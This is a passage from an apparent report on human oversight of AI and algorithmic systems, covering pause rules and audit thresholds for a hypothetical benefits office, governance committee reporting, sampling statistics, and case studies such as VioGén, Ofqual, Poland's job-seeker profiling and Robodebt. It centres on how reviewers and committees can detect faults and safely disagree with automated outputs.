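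The answering service also needs staff. Virginia Mason had five safety specialists covering a 24-hour hotline. PeaceHealth, another American hospital group, has trained nearly 100 employees to take turns responding to its "Safety STOP" calls on top of their usual jobs.

An AI workflow differs from a ward in one way that matters for needless stops. A nurse who refuses to start chemotherapy delays one patient, but a caseworker who turns off the drafting system delays 2,000 claimants. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on its size:

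pause if the chance that the fault is real > cost of the pause ÷ harm it would prevent.

Anyone can be allowed to make a small pause, but larger pauses need stronger evidence or a more senior person. Holding 40 payslip drafts for an afternoon might do a twentieth of the harm that a real fault would do in that time, so a suspected 5% chance of a fault is enough to justify holding them. If stopping the whole office would do half as much harm as it could prevent, the manager should think a fault is more likely than not before stopping it.

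### A sample rule

The benefits office could write its rule like this. The numbers are illustrative, and another office would have to base them on its own normal error rate and workload.

1. Any reviewer may hold any case. Any reviewer may also pause one type of draft, such as those based on payslips, without asking permission. The duty manager answers within 15 minutes. If nobody answers, the pause continues.
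2. If the random audit finds nine or more seriously wrong drafts in five working days, the duty manager holds all drafts that reduce or stop a payment, and the maintenance team investigates.
3. The duty manager suspends the affected workflow, without a meeting, if the audit finds 12 or more, if a wrong output has cost someone their home or their only income and the cause may affect others, or if the share of drafts recommending a cut reaches one and a half times its usual level and nobody can explain it that day.
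4. Within an hour, the duty manager tells the reviewers, the head of service, the maintenance team, the supplier and every office that receives the outputs. The chair of the governance committee hears the same day.
5. The maintenance team lists every output since the system last worked correctly, including those that reviewers accepted. Staff recheck reduced and stopped payments first, from the original documents, and the office repays and writes to anyone it has wronged.
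6. The head of service may permit a restart once the maintenance team has fixed the fault and someone outside that team has tested the repair on 100 past cases of the kind that failed. A person checks every draft of that kind for the first week. The reviewer who raised the alarm receives an explanation.

The two audit thresholds account for chance variation in the number of errors found. The office audits 36 random drafts a day, or 180 a week, and normally expects 3% of them to be wrong, which is between five and six a week. If auditors find every error in their sample, chance alone will produce the following results.

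| Errors found in a week | Happens by chance at the normal 3% rate | Happens if the error rate doubles to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | About one week in 10 | About three weeks in 4 |
| 12 or more | About one week in 100 | About two weeks in 5 |

If the office suspended the whole workflow at nine errors, it would have about five needless stops a year and would soon ignore the rule. Waiting for 12 would often leave a doubled error rate undetected for a fortnight or more. Nine errors therefore trigger a limited hold that claimants barely notice, and 12 trigger a full suspension. Neither threshold would catch a rare fault that affects only people paid in euros, because the audit might sample only one of them a month. To catch that kind of fault, the office still depends on the caseworker who looked at the payslip.

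Even if the repaired system handles all 100 past cases correctly in the test before a restart, the fault could still affect up to about 3% of similar cases, so people keep checking those drafts for another week.

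## What does a quarterly governance committee need to see?

A duty manager can suspend a faulty workflow between meetings, but the governance committee decides whether the office should use the AI system at all. The committee needs different evidence for that decision than the reviewer needs to check outputs.

| | Reviewer | Governance committee |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of decision | One output | One AI system and everyone it affects |
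| Time available | Seconds or minutes | Perhaps 13 minutes per system each quarter |
| Evidence | The patient's message, the payslip, the record | Audits, complaints, incidents and a few full cases |
| Possible actions | Accept, edit, reject, ask for help | Continue, restrict, change, suspend or retire the system |
| Typical way of failing | Accepts a plausible draft without opening the source | Accepts a good average without asking whom it leaves out |

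A committee at an American hospital would have roughly 13 minutes for each kind of AI use if it covered them all in a two-hour meeting. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a survey of 2,203 hospitals. Those that used AI did so for about nine purposes on average, such as writing visit notes and predicting which inpatients will deteriorate.

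The invented benefits office could restrict the system by no longer letting it read foreign payslips. It could change the system by installing a new version or giving reviewers more time.

### A two-page report

The first page holds the numbers. The numbers in this example are invented, and assume that the office's reviewers quickly look at all 125,000 drafts in the quarter while auditors carefully check 36 randomly chosen drafts a day.

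| Item | This quarter | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 125,000 drafts, 410 of them outside the approved uses | Work on which nobody has tested the system |
| Wrong AI drafts in the random audit | 68 of 2,250, or 3.0% (2.4–3.8%) | Whether the AI is getting worse |
| Wrong final decisions in the same audit | 48 of 2,250, or 2.1% (1.6–2.8%) | How many errors reach claimants |
| Results by group | Foreign payslips: 18 of 60 drafts wrong, or 30% (20–43%) | Whether the errors fall on a few people |
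| Review time | Median 70 seconds, but under 15 for one draft in ten | Whether reviewers could have opened the source |
| Overrides | 3,440 drafts, or 2.8% | Sudden changes and differences between teams |
| Appeals and complaints | 310 decided, 118 upheld | What the upheld ones have in common |
| Incidents | Two pauses, and one claimant wrongly left without income | Whether an old fault has returned |
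| System changes | New drafting model on 9 October | Whether other rows moved afterwards |
| Staff concerns | Five unresolved, the oldest after 71 days | Who owes the staff an answer |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which allow for chance in which drafts the auditors sampled. The true number of wrong drafts in the quarter could plausibly be from 3,000 to 4,800. If the previous audit found 2.7%, the committee has no good reason to think the AI has got worse.

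The two audit rows belong together. Reviewers corrected 41 of the 68 wrong drafts, but they also spoiled 21 good ones, so 48 wrong decisions went out. A committee that saw only the first row would know about the AI and nothing about the review. (Seeded errors give a second measure of the reviewers.)

Every figure needs a denominator, meaning the total it is a share of. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a review of 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork, recommends setting denominators before launch. One hospital's in-house language model had 322 registered users. Of the 91 people who completed a survey, 44% said it saved them at least half an hour a week, so the group saving that much time could be as small as 40 people, or 12% of registered users.

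Averages can also hide who benefits. Wang and Wang describe a trial of AI-drafted messages in which response time fell by 13 seconds on average, but by 23 seconds for support staff and only three for clinicians. A committee that used the average to justify booking more patients per doctor would overestimate how much time doctors had saved.

The row for system changes should include changes around the AI as well as new versions of it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that changes in patients, devices or coding systems can shift a model's behaviour even when nobody has modified it. If the office uses a second AI model to grade drafts for the audit, that model can change too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having it periodically regrade the same set of expert-marked cases to see whether its grades change. Experts also have to check some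 fresh cases, because the old ones can't show whether the model handles new kinds of case.

The supplier will know about some changes to the system before the office does. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* advises dividing monitoring duties between supplier and user in the purchase contract. Without a clause requiring notice of updates, the office may first learn of one when staff suddenly start overriding more of the system's outputs.

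Somebody has to interpret the figures before the meeting. Gaube and colleagues assign this to senior clinicians and safety staff, who review the signals weekly or monthly, and after any incident or update, to try to tell real faults from chance. They also watch for signs a committee might overlook, such as IT tickets and unusually slow processing. The committee then needs only their conclusion and the number behind it.

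### What a clean audit can prove

Suppose a clinic sends 10,000 AI-drafted replies in a quarter. Auditors check 300 at random and find no serious errors, and the report to the committee gives the error rate as zero.

The audit supports a weaker conclusion. If a share *p* of all replies is wrong, the chance of drawing *n* replies with no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

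upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

For 300 replies, the limit is about 1%. If 1% of the clinic's replies were wrong, an audit of this size would still find none of them about one time in 20. The clinic could therefore have sent as many as 100 seriously wrong replies without the audit detecting any.

Suppose that 15 of the 300 replies went to patients who need an interpreter. None of those was wrong either, but the limit for a sample of 15 is about 18%. These patients received around 500 replies in the quarter, so up to 90 could have been wrong. The 18% is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true rate may well be close to zero. But if the report shows "0%" for this group just as it does for everyone else, the committee will think it knows far more than it does.

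The clinic would need to check 59 replies from this group and find no errors to bring the group's limit down to 5%. An audit's precision depends mainly on how many cases the auditors check and much less on what share of the total those cases are, so a small group needs nearly as many checks as a large one.

These limits also assume that auditors notice every error. If they notice 80%, the limit for the whole clinic rises from 1% to about 1.2%. Like reviewers, auditors who start from the AI's text are likely to miss what it left out. *Beyond Time Saved*, a paper on AI-written clinical notes, suggests a remedy that needs no new equipment. For about one note in 20, or one a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, the clinician writes or dictates a short version before looking at the AI's, then compares the two.

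### Sampling small groups on purpose

Random sampling represents each group in proportion to its size, so the audit included only 15 replies to patients with interpreters. In stratified sampling, the auditors divide the outputs into groups, or strata, and draw a random sample of a chosen size from each.

The clinic could spend the same 300 checks like this. The errors are invented.

| | Replies in the quarter | Checked | Wrong | Error rate |
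|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interpreter | 9,500 | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Interpreter | 500 | 100 | 8 | 8% (4–15%) |

The auditors found 12 errors in 300 replies, but the clinic's overall rate isn't 4%, because a third of the sample came from a twentieth of the patients. Each rate has to count in proportion to the size of its group:

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 8% = 2.3%.

If auditors had checked only 15 replies from the smaller group, they would have had a 29% chance of finding no errors there, even though 8% of that group's replies were wrong. Stratifying makes the estimate for the other patients slightly less precise, since auditors check 200 of their replies instead of about 285, but the trade-off seems well worth it.

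An office can also divide outputs by what is at stake or by what the reviewer did. In the benefits office, reviewers reject only about 55 of the 2,000 drafts each day, so a random sample of 36 drafts contains about one rejection. If the committee wants to know how many rejections are mistaken, the auditors have to sample additional rejected drafts.

The more groups a report covers, the more false alarms it will raise. If the committee compares ten groups each quarter, and each comparison has a 5% chance of looking alarming by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. When a group looks alarming, it is usually sensible to check more of its cases straight away, because waiting for the next quarterly report would leave people exposed to a fault that may be real.

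Few hospitals seem to do any of this. None of the 17 studies that Wang and Wang reviewed included a working assessment of equity, by which they mean a comparison of access, errors and benefits between groups. They chose the studies for relevance rather than at random, so this doesn't show that nobody does it. They are right that missing results for a group are evidence of uncertainty, and a committee shouldn't read them as evidence of equal treatment.

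### When police agree with the computer 95% of the time

Spain's VioGén system estimates how likely a woman who has reported a violent partner or former partner is to be attacked again. Police use the estimate when deciding how much protection to give her. Officers could change the tool's risk level, but a 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation found that they kept it in 95% of cases.

This figure alone can't establish that the officers were rubber-stamping, though it would worry most people and critics often cite it as proof. The three invented police forces below each have 1,000 cases and 50 overrides.

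| | Tool's errors | Errors corrected | Correct levels changed for the worse | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Force B | 50 | 5 | 45 | 90 |
| Force C | 200 | 50 | 0 | 150 |

Officers in all three forces agree with the tool 95% of the time. Those in force A catch every error, those in force B nearly double the number of errors, and those in force C make only good changes but leave three-quarters of a bad tool's mistakes in place. The agreement rate therefore doesn't show the committee how well review is working. A target for overrides wouldn't help either, because officers could meet it by changing levels at random.

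Wang and Wang make the same argument about how much clinicians edit AI drafts. A low edit rate may mean the drafts are good, the review is superficial, or reviewers are showing automation bias. They add that nobody can tell these apart unless the hospital has written down who should review which output, and when.

To interpret the 95%, the committee would need a careful second assessment of some cases where officers agreed with the tool and some where they didn't. Cases of agreement matter most, since accepting a level that is too low can leave a woman without protection. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends the same when one AI system screens another's work, with random and high-risk samples from both the accepted and the rejected outputs.

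A change in the override rate is more useful than its level. If overrides fall from 5% to 2% in the month after an update, either the tool has improved or the officers have stopped checking its outputs, and an audit of 100 recent cases should show which.

### Full cases

The second page of the report should show three or four cases from beginning to end. The woman on the reflux drug who wrote in about nausea would make a good one. Her case counts only as one override in the first page's figures, but here the committee would see her message, the AI's draft about diet, the doctor's question about pregnancy, and how long the doctor took.

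Good average results can hide frequent errors. Wang and Wang describe a study of AI-drafted discharge summaries for rehabilitation patients, in which the median completion time fell from 23 minutes to ten and staff found the tool easy to use. But nine of the 11 summaries that researchers checked for safety contained at least one error that a therapist had to deal with. The sample is tiny, but a committee shown only the time saved would have approved the tool without asking any questions.

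*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* gives an example from voice-based patient monitoring. The system completed 94% of its questions about daily activities and fewer than 10% of its questions about treatment. If it asked mostly about daily activities, its overall completion rate could look excellent even though it collected almost nothing about treatment.

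Whoever picks the cases can mislead the committee, even unintentionally. Managers may prefer a mistake that a reviewer caught, while a critic of the system will bring the worst case. One reasonable mix is the quarter's most serious harm, a near miss, a case chosen by a frontline worker, and one picked at random from the accepted outputs. The random case will usually be unremarkable, but it is useful because it shows how the system behaves on an ordinary day.

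Individual cases can't show how common a problem is. A terrible one may come from a fault that the maintenance team has already fixed, so the committee should look at the audit before it suspends anything. But a case can reveal a harm that nobody was counting. If the claimant who was left without income spent three weeks trying to reach someone who could correct the file, the next report probably needs a row for how long corrections take.

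### Deciding beforehand what the figures mean

A committee that sees a 2.1% error rate with no agreed standard will tend to decide that 2.1% is fine. Wang and Wang propose setting three kinds of threshold in advance.

Breaking a stop rule suspends the system, however well it performs on other measures. Examples of breaches are serious uncorrected errors, unauthorised disclosure of data, and outputs that bypass human review. Stop rules are described as "non-compensable" because saved time cannot make up for breaking one. A progression criterion governs expansion, so a system that misses it can stay where it is but may not spread to another office. A value target compares the system with the old way of working, for instance on total staff time per case, including audits.

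The confidence interval matters for the second kind. Say the benefits office may extend the system to a neighbouring district only if fewer than 2.5% of final decisions are wrong. The estimate of 2.1% is below the limit, but the interval runs up to 2.8%, so the office hasn't yet shown that it meets the criterion. The committee could keep the system at its current size and ask for a larger audit. For a stop rule, uncertainty should count in favour of stopping, so a credible sign of serious harm is enough to suspend the system, even without proof.

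Wang and Wang say that nobody has tested their scheme, and they give no numbers that apply everywhere. Its main benefit may be that agreeing in advance on what counts as a bad result makes it harder to explain one away.

The committee should also keep faster work separate from better results for patients. In one randomised trial, AI helped hospitals check their sepsis care and gave staff feedback. Compliance with the recommended steps rose from 70.1% to 82.9%, but the researchers detected no change in intensive care admissions or deaths within 30 days. The AI may still have been worth having, but it would be false to report the rise in compliance as lives saved.

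Before deciding whether to install a new version, the office can run it in the background. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls this silent deployment. The software processes real cases and logs its outputs, but no one making decisions sees them. Auditors can then compare the old and new versions on the same payslips without exposing claimants to the new version's errors.

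### What hospitals check after launch

Many hospitals don't yet collect the data this report would need. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* found that in 2024, 58.1% of American hospitals using machine learning monitored it after launch. The share of hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy rose between 2023 and 2024, as did the share that evaluated them for bias.

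| Hospitals that evaluated all or most models for | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Bias | 45% | 56.9% |

The hospitals reported these figures themselves. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the survey asked what proportion of a hospital's predictive AI had undergone each type of evaluation on local data. A hospital that checked overall accuracy once, in the first month, could give the same answer as one that ran a stratified audit every quarter.

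The questions were also about predictive AI, such as sepsis warnings, and many hospitals have since adopted generative AI. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% used it in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier, and that 73% used it to write notes from clinical encounters. Their paper has no figures on how many of these hospitals check the notes.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) cites a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments but doesn't name it. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing, but none of the studies described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. The article's title overstates this finding, because researchers often write up a project before or soon after launch, and a hospital may have an oversight routine that the paper leaves out. Still, it would be odd if all 12 teams had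 such a routine and none mentioned it.

*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* retrospectively applied a readiness checklist for the National Health Service to two British deployments. When the systems went live, data protection and purchasing were relatively complete, but staff readiness, local testing, and rules for monitoring and stopping the systems were less so. Two cases can't represent a health service, but the pattern is plausible because a hospital legally needs the data protection and purchasing documents to buy software, and can easily switch it on without the rest.

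Regulatory approval doesn't guarantee that an AI tool has been tested on patient outcomes or will be monitored after launch. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review which found that 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after launch. They describe current monitoring as mostly manual, sporadic and reactive, and want statistical tests that need as few expert-checked cases as possible, because hospitals lack expert time.

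Without an audit, a committee mostly hears about complaints and serious incidents. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) considers these signals unlikely to be enough for generative AI. For example, a patient who never learns that a draft omitted a warning can't complain about it. A new committee may therefore have to leave most of the report's rows blank at its first meeting. It should ask for the random audit first, because nearly every other row is hard to interpret without it.

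### A committee that can say no

Good evidence is of little use to a committee that can't act on it, and its members can be as careless or compromised as anyone else. Johann Laux, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, starts from that assumption in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Democracies hold elections, divide powers and let citizens go to court rather than simply trusting officials to be honest and capable. Laux derives six principles for overseeing AI from this tradition. For the benefits office's committee, they might mean the following.

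1. **Justification.** The office explains why it needs the system and why it expects people to be able to oversee it.
2. **Periodical mandates.** Members serve fixed terms. The system's approval also expires after a year, so keeping it takes a fresh decision.
3. **Collective decisions.** A caseworker, a statistician and someone from a claimants' organisation vote alongside the managers.
4. **Limited competence of institutions.** "Competence" here means legal power. The team that bought the system doesn't choose the auditors or write the report.
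5. **Justiciability and accountability.** Claimants can challenge decisions before an independent body, and named people answer for failures of oversight.
6. **Transparency.** The office publishes the two-page report, with personal details removed from the cases.

The second could help most when a committee has only 13 minutes, because a system that nobody has time to discuss would otherwise continue by default. But if approval lapsed overnight, 2,000 claimants a day would be left waiting, so the office would need several months' warning and a tested fallback. The fourth is probably the hardest for a small council, where the person who understands the system best is often the one who bought it.

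These are principles from political theory, and Laux doesn't show that committees following them catch more errors. In an Oxford Internet Institute podcast in February 2026, Laux said that such arrangements are rarely tested. He described an organisation that hands its overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors and ticks off "instructed". Checking whether the instructions worked would mean testing the overseer afterwards, which is slow and expensive. Laux also cited research in which people trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was in the loop. That trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective, and the same must be true when an ineffective committee reassures the public.

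England's 2020 exam grades are a warning for governance committees. Ofqual's algorithm adjusted teachers' predictions using each school's past results, and the EDPS notes that the reductions fell disproportionately on students from disadvantaged backgrounds. The Royal Statistical Society had offered to help review the algorithm but faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Ofqual's own advisory group, which had no power, couldn't make up for this. Ofqual withdrew the grades four days after students received their A-level results.

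National totals would have looked normal to that group, because the algorithm was meant to keep grades in line with earlier years and was doing so. Results by type of school, and the full case of one strong student at a school with weak past results, would have made the problem much easier to see, although the group could still only have advised.

A committee's terms of reference should therefore state which of the five actions it can order itself. If management can overrule a suspension, it should have to do so in writing, and the office should publish the reasons. The committee also needs a budget for audits and for the fallback, because without one the only action it can afford is continuing.

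## What makes it safe for a reviewer to disagree?

Disagreeing with an AI system can get a reviewer into trouble with managers, colleagues or courts, and can put them behind schedule. Agreeing is usually safer for the reviewer, because if the output is wrong, they have made the same mistake as a tool the organisation bought and recommended.

### Nurses who need permission

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure the algorithm had ignored his leukaemia. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, Beebe said that nurses had to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an exception, and that she could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. She drew the patient's blood, which exposed him to a risk of infection and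 extra cost, and the test was negative.

The medical center told the Journal that the protocol was recommended but not required, and that it doesn't discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly breach standards of care. Both sides may be sincere. But a nurse who believes she needs permission will act as if she does, so the hospital has to make sure staff know the real rule.

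The same article reports a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United. About a quarter said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they weren't allowed to, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. In a larger survey in 2024, the union found that 40% of nurses in facilities with predictive scores couldn't change a score to reflect their own judgement. The union campaigns against hospital AI, so nurses with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. A nurse who can't change a score may still be free to treat the patient differently.

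Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how a colleague pressed a nurse to follow a sepsis alert in a Nevada emergency department. After the alert flagged an elderly woman, the charge nurse told Adam Hart, a nurse for 14 years, to give her intravenous fluids. Hart saw that she had a dialysis catheter and warned that so much fluid could fill her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the order, but Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid. Hart's objection was clinical, but it looked like disobedience because the protocol treated the prediction as an instruction.

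A tight time limit penalises reviewers who disagree, even if nobody intends it to. Reviewers in the invented benefits office have 86 seconds per draft, so a caseworker who spends 15 minutes disputing one falls about ten drafts behind. Surveillance can add to this pressure. *Kaiser nurses say AI, workplace surveillance are making their jobs worse* (Johnson, 2026) reports that nurses who answer advice and triage calls at the health group Kaiser Permanente say such monitoring threatens their duty of care.

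### The safer way to be wrong

A radiologist who disagrees with an AI also has to consider how a jury would judge that decision. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about radiologists who had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers varied what they told the jurors about AI. These are the results for the brain case.

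| What the jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50% |
| The AI also found nothing, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the same bleed in every version. The mistake looked no worse when the AI also missed the bleed than when the radiologist worked alone, but it looked much worse when the AI had already found it.

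This makes agreement the defensive choice. If the radiologist accepts a false alarm, the patient has an unnecessary follow-up scan and probably doesn't sue. If the radiologist dismisses a true alarm, the AI's flag becomes evidence for the other side. A flag is worth dismissing only when the chance of a bleed is below

cost of a needless follow-up ÷ (cost of a needless follow-up + cost of a miss).

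Suppose a missed bleed harms a patient 50 times as much as a needless scan. A doctor who considered only the patient would dismiss a flag when the chance of a bleed was below about 2%. If a miss would be 1,000 times as bad for the doctor as ordering the scan, a doctor who considered only their own interests would dismiss the flag only below 0.1%. Patients whose risk is between 0.1% and 2% would then have scans that are likely to do them more harm than good. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says radiologists have an incentive to agree because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high".

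Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up study from March 2026 with 282 participants, in which the AI flagged a bleed that the radiologist missed. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after the flag, nearly 75% of the mock jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. The share fell to 53% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after the flag. Judging first didn't improve accuracy in a heart sound experiment, so a hospital might adopt double reading for legal protection and spend the extra time without making anyone safer.

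Experts who judge a doctor's decision may be affected too. German courts usually rely on medical experts they appoint themselves. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 248 German physicians and 2,560 American and German laypeople to rate how reasonable a doctor's decision was, on a scale from 1 to 7. The doctor had given a cancer patient either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, with or against an AI's advice, and the patient had come to harm.

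| Raters | Dose given | AI had advised it | AI had advised against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US laypeople | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| US laypeople | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German physicians | Nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German laypeople | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German laypeople | Nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 |

In every row, the same dose looked more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, although the differences for the German physicians' standard dose and the German laypeople's nonstandard dose, two of the six, were small enough to be chance. Most ratings were well above the midpoint of 4, so disagreeing with the AI made a doctor look less reasonable but not reckless.

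All these participants read short invented cases, whereas real trials have lawyers, witnesses and long deliberations. Radiologists may also worry less once they know a system. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* evaluated AI that prioritises chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service. In interviews, some radiologists said they were wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable doing so. They had the patient's history and earlier images, which the software didn't use.

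Fear of liability can change clinical decisions before any lawsuit. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (Madeira, Águas and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists, most of whom reported practising defensively. Those who did were more often young and inexperienced, and previous complaints were not the main difference between them and their colleagues. The survey wasn't about AI, but it suggests that a hospital can't assume only doctors who have been sued fear liability.

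A formal right to override the AI can increase a reviewer's risk of being held liable. Bonnie Castillo, then head of National Nurses United, told US senators that employers and AI companies regularly use clinicians' right to override as a reason to hold the clinicians liable for any harm (Castillo (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*). A benefits caseworker is less likely to face a jury trial, so the line manager's reaction probably matters more than liability.

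### Poland's three profiles

The Polish government began profiling job seekers in 2014 to standardise decisions across the country and make spending more "rational", according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*. An adviser interviewed each person and entered preset answers. The software then calculated the person's employability and put them in one of three categories. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to land in the third category, which reduced their chances of getting help.

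Advisers could change the category but rarely did. The heavy workloads and pressure from managers that the EDPS describes explain this better than blind trust, because in the government's own evaluation 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The advisers' doubts were reasonable. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that the designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of their analysis.

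Job seekers could do little to support an adviser who had doubts. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry told advisers to hide the questionnaire and its preset answers from job seekers to guard against cheating. The algorithm was also confidential. According to HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, the questions became public only after the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, intervened, and the scoring rules followed after a court judgment. The foundation also called for a right to appeal against the category.

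The challenge eventually came from outside the job centres, when Poland's Human Rights Commissioner took the scheme to the Constitutional Court. The Commissioner's largely formal argument was that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use. The scheme ended in 2019, after five years in which its own users' low opinion of it had little effect.

### Robodebt's targets

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic rather than AI, and frontline staff could see what was wrong with it. It took a person's annual income from tax data, averaged it over the year, and compared the result with what they had reported while on benefits. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then correctly reported no income during six months on benefits. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that income comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person would appear to have hidden A$13,000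 and would have to prove otherwise.

The scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reports. The Royal Commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to an overview by the financial regulator APRA (2024).

In 2014, before the robodebt scheme began, Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department that would run it, had reservations about the lack of testing. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, notes that the Commission's report also describes anonymous public servants who felt silenced when they raised concerns, some of whom left the public service. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people. The Canberra Times reports that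 nobody listened to her, and she retired in 2017.

Targets help explain why. Karen Harfield, a general manager, told the Commission that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the government's budget targets required more interventions, according to The New Daily (2022). Another compliance officer testified that an office spreadsheet ranked staff by the calls they made and the debts they raised. When he and his colleagues pointed out errors, managers told them that questioning policy wasn't their job. An officer who stopped to check a doubtful debt would have ranked below one who simply raised it.

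The government stopped averaging after the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. In March 2026, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared the other four of corruption (NACC (2026)). One of the two had intentionally misled officials in another department in 2015, while the proposal for cabinet was being prepared. Staff who objected suffered for it within months or years, but these findings took more than a decade.

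### Putting the employer first

Reviewers may protect their employer's interests without any manager telling them to. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment for the European Commission in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. Some received recommendations from a discriminatory AI, and others from one programmed to be fair.

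Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. They often disagreed with the AI, but their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination because they were no more likely to reject discriminatory advice. Decisions were less biased by gender when the AI was fair, though participants' own prejudices still influenced the outcome.

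In later interviews, volunteers from the experiment said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override the AI. These volunteers may differ from the participants who weren't interviewed, and an experiment can't reproduce the fear of losing a real job. Still, these professionals were already free to disagree, so more protection would not have been enough. They would also have needed to know that their employer wanted them to reject unfair advice, even at some cost to the business.

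### Six measures

The following measures address different penalties for disagreement, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Measure | Penalty it reduces | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent second opinion | Standing alone against the AI | Breast screening studies show that it catches more cancers, but with more false alarms |
| Reply to every concern | Speaking up for nothing | One hospital's own figures, without a comparison hospital |
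| Judging a decision on what was known then | Blame with hindsight | Indirect, from mock juries |
| Confidential route past the line manager | Retaliation | A proposal, though Robodebt shows the need |
| Time credit for difficult cases | Falling behind | A proposal |
| No individual override quotas | A bad ranking | A proposal, though Robodebt shows the danger |

A caseworker who disagrees with the AI should be able to ask a colleague to judge the case without seeing either answer. If the colleague reaches the same view, the caseworker no longer has to defend it alone. The screening studies measured how many cancers a second reader finds, so they can't show whether having one makes the first reader more willing to disagree.

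Every concern needs a reply that says what somebody checked and what will happen next. If the invented office receives 40 concerns a month and each reply takes 15 minutes, replying will take ten hours a month. Virginia Mason's deadlines for resolving alerts may be one reason its staff kept reporting, though the hospital made other changes too.

When a reviewer rejects an AI recommendation that turns out to have been right, two colleagues should review the decision without knowing the outcome, using the file as it stood that day, which the minimal record preserves. They should judge whether a careful caseworker with the same file and the same amount of time could have done the same. They should also know how often the AI is wrong about such cases, since mock jurors were more forgiving when they knew an AI's error rates. The same test should apply to a reviewer who used stop authority for what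 proved to be a false alarm.

Confidential complaints should go to someone who can investigate and doesn't report to the manager concerned, such as the chair of the governance committee. Confidential complaints are usually better than anonymous ones because the investigator can ask questions and reply. In a team of eight, though, the details of a case may reveal who complained, so the investigator should ask about several similar cases at once. According to The Standard, the Robodebt Royal Commission also recommended that senior staff spend time in frontline services, which would let them see problems before anyone has to risk reporting them.

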